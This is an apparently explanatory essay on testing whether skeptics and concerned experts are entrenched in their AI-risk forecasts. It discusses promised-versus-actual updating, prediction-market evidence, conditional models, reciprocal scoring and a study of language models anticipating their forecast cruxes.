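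Once an event has happened, researchers can compare how much people said it would change their estimates with how much it did. If people consistently change their estimates less than they promised after unwelcome events, but not after welcome ones, that would be some of the best evidence of entrenchment. If they keep their promises and the camps remain far apart, entrenchment becomes a poor explanation. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again from 2030. The comparison could start sooner with the 2023 group, because AI has already met the condition of the mathematics question, but both camps promised such small changes that they might be hard to distinguish from noise.

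Other news will always arrive at the same time, as *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) found with prediction markets. The study asked eight language models to propose an earlier event that would inform each of 293 market questions. It then compared each question's average price in the 24 hours before the event resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. On a logarithmic measure like the 2023 study's, the best model's events scored 0.016 bits and a randomly chosen moment scored 0.007, so nearly half of the best score could be ordinary drift.

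One market question was whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. The price moved sharply when police arrested two suspects, a change worth 0.135 bits. When prosecutors filed charges four days later, traders had already reacted, and the change was worth only 0.002 bits. Similarly, people may change their AI estimates months before a question officially resolves. A survey just before and after the resolution would find no change, and researchers might wrongly conclude that respondents had broken their promises. Regular surveys would avoid this mistake.

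People who exaggerate in a bet risk losing money, but bets mostly test beliefs about the near future. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by passing for human in conversation. That bet was worth only 0.27% of the maximum to the superforecasters McCaslin and colleagues surveyed. Paying people to revise as promised wouldn't help much, because they could report the promised number without believing it.

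### Using the other camp's model

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests putting your own probabilities into someone else's breakdown of a problem. Wesley's model, for example, gives humanity about even odds if researchers don't solve his two technical problems, and no risk otherwise. A skeptic who thinks researchers have a 20% chance of failing would get a 10% risk. To get 0.1%, the skeptic would have to be 99.8% sure that researchers will succeed.

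If skeptics enter ordinary-looking numbers into the model, get 10% and still estimate the risk at 0.1%, they must reject the model itself. A difference in worldview predicts this result, and the skeptics should be able to explain what the model leaves out. If they get about 0.1%, the camps disagree about facts the model already covers. Entrenchment would look more likely if people revised their inputs after seeing an answer they disliked, so researchers should record the inputs before showing anyone the result. Each camp should also use its model to predict this decade's events, since similar predictions would favor the explanation that the evidence is undiagnostic.

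However, people can put numbers into a model without believing any of it. The number of steps in the model also affects the answer, so each camp should write its own model and let the other comment on it before anyone enters numbers.

Reciprocal scoring can show whether people understand the model they reject. It rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts, so the organizers can pay out immediately. The 2022 tournament used it for forecasts about 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment that supported this choice, in which 1,284 people forecast quantities such as oil prices a few weeks ahead. The method matched ordinary scoring on the main measure of accuracy but did slightly worse on a second, which used each person's full range of forecasts.

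*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for catastrophic risks and would also score people on how well they predict which questions and explanations others will find most useful. But the theory behind reciprocal scoring assumes that everyone who works hard on a question expects other careful people to reach the same answer, and the AI camps don't expect that. Within a camp, the method could reward conformity, because a skeptic who has to match other skeptics should answer about 0.1%, and a concerned participant who has to match the concerned should answer about 25%, even if they privately doubt those numbers. The method is more useful for testing whether each camp can predict the other's answers, but success would show only that they understood each other.

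### A dispute with a known answer

Repeating the whole study on a different subject would help show whether the result has anything to do with AI. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether another topic with similarly large disagreements would produce similar results, and the institute has already tried conditional trees on baseball games. The ideal subject would be a scientific dispute whose answer the organizers know and the participants don't, such as one settled by an unpublished experiment. The same people should take part, with the same number of hours and calls, and the organizers should release the evidence gradually.

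If people whose AI estimates stay put converge on the right answer to a non-AI question with strong evidence, they aren't generally rigid, and weak evidence becomes a better explanation for their stable AI estimates. Entrenchment becomes more likely if they ignore that strong evidence. The worldview explanation would gain support if the people who trust theory on AI also trust it in an unrelated dispute. If resilience is the explanation, the people who barely move will mostly be those who were already right.

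One dispute wouldn't be enough, because *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes about 100 separate questions to reliably distinguish accurate forecasters from lucky ones. A more basic problem is that few people's careers or reputations depend on a baseball game, so participants could be open-minded about an unrelated subject like that and still be entrenched about AI.

### Do people know what their estimates depend on?

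Most of these tests assume that people can name the questions that matter to them. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on language models, which can repeat a forecast without remembering earlier attempts. One model forecast 59 basketball games nine times each, using prepared scouting reports. Another forecast 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about 30 times each, doing new web searches each time.

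The researchers used a model to compare pairs of forecasts and find the factual questions on which they disagreed. They also asked a model to predict what those questions would be without seeing any forecasts. They then grouped questions that the same evidence would settle and counted how many groups contained questions from both lists. They shuffled the labels to see how much overlap chance would produce. They repeated this with questions taken from a single forecast.

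| Source of the questions | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: shuffled | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Taken from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted and real questions were largely about different things, and they overlapped much less than chance would produce. For one game, a model predicted that the forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive, but one of their actual disagreements was about how often Iowa State had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. Asking for more specific questions narrowed the gap between the overlap and the chance level by about a third, but only because the chance level fell.

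If people are similar, the 2023 participants may have named the wrong questions, and their low scores would be a poor measure of how open they were to evidence. Researchers could check this by asking each person to write out their reasoning from scratch on several occasions, then looking for factual claims that change along with the estimate.

The main objection is that Reber and colleagues count every question equally, so the models may have missed only questions that hardly affected the forecasts. The model that made the basketball predictions was also small, and on Metaculus the predictor didn't see the search results that the forecasts used. A language model's repeated forecasts also differ partly by chance, while a person who has argued about AI risk for years may know very well what their estimate depends on.

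### Nobody can score the estimates in time

McCaslin and colleagues posted their main question, and four of the most informative earlier ones, on Metaculus in August 2024. The series closes in July 2100. Until then, researchers can check whether people revise their estimates consistently, but not whether their initial estimates were accurate. A skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned researcher at 25% could both rate evidence fairly, understand each other's models and revise exactly as they promised. This would show that neither was entrenched, but not whose estimate was closer to the truth.
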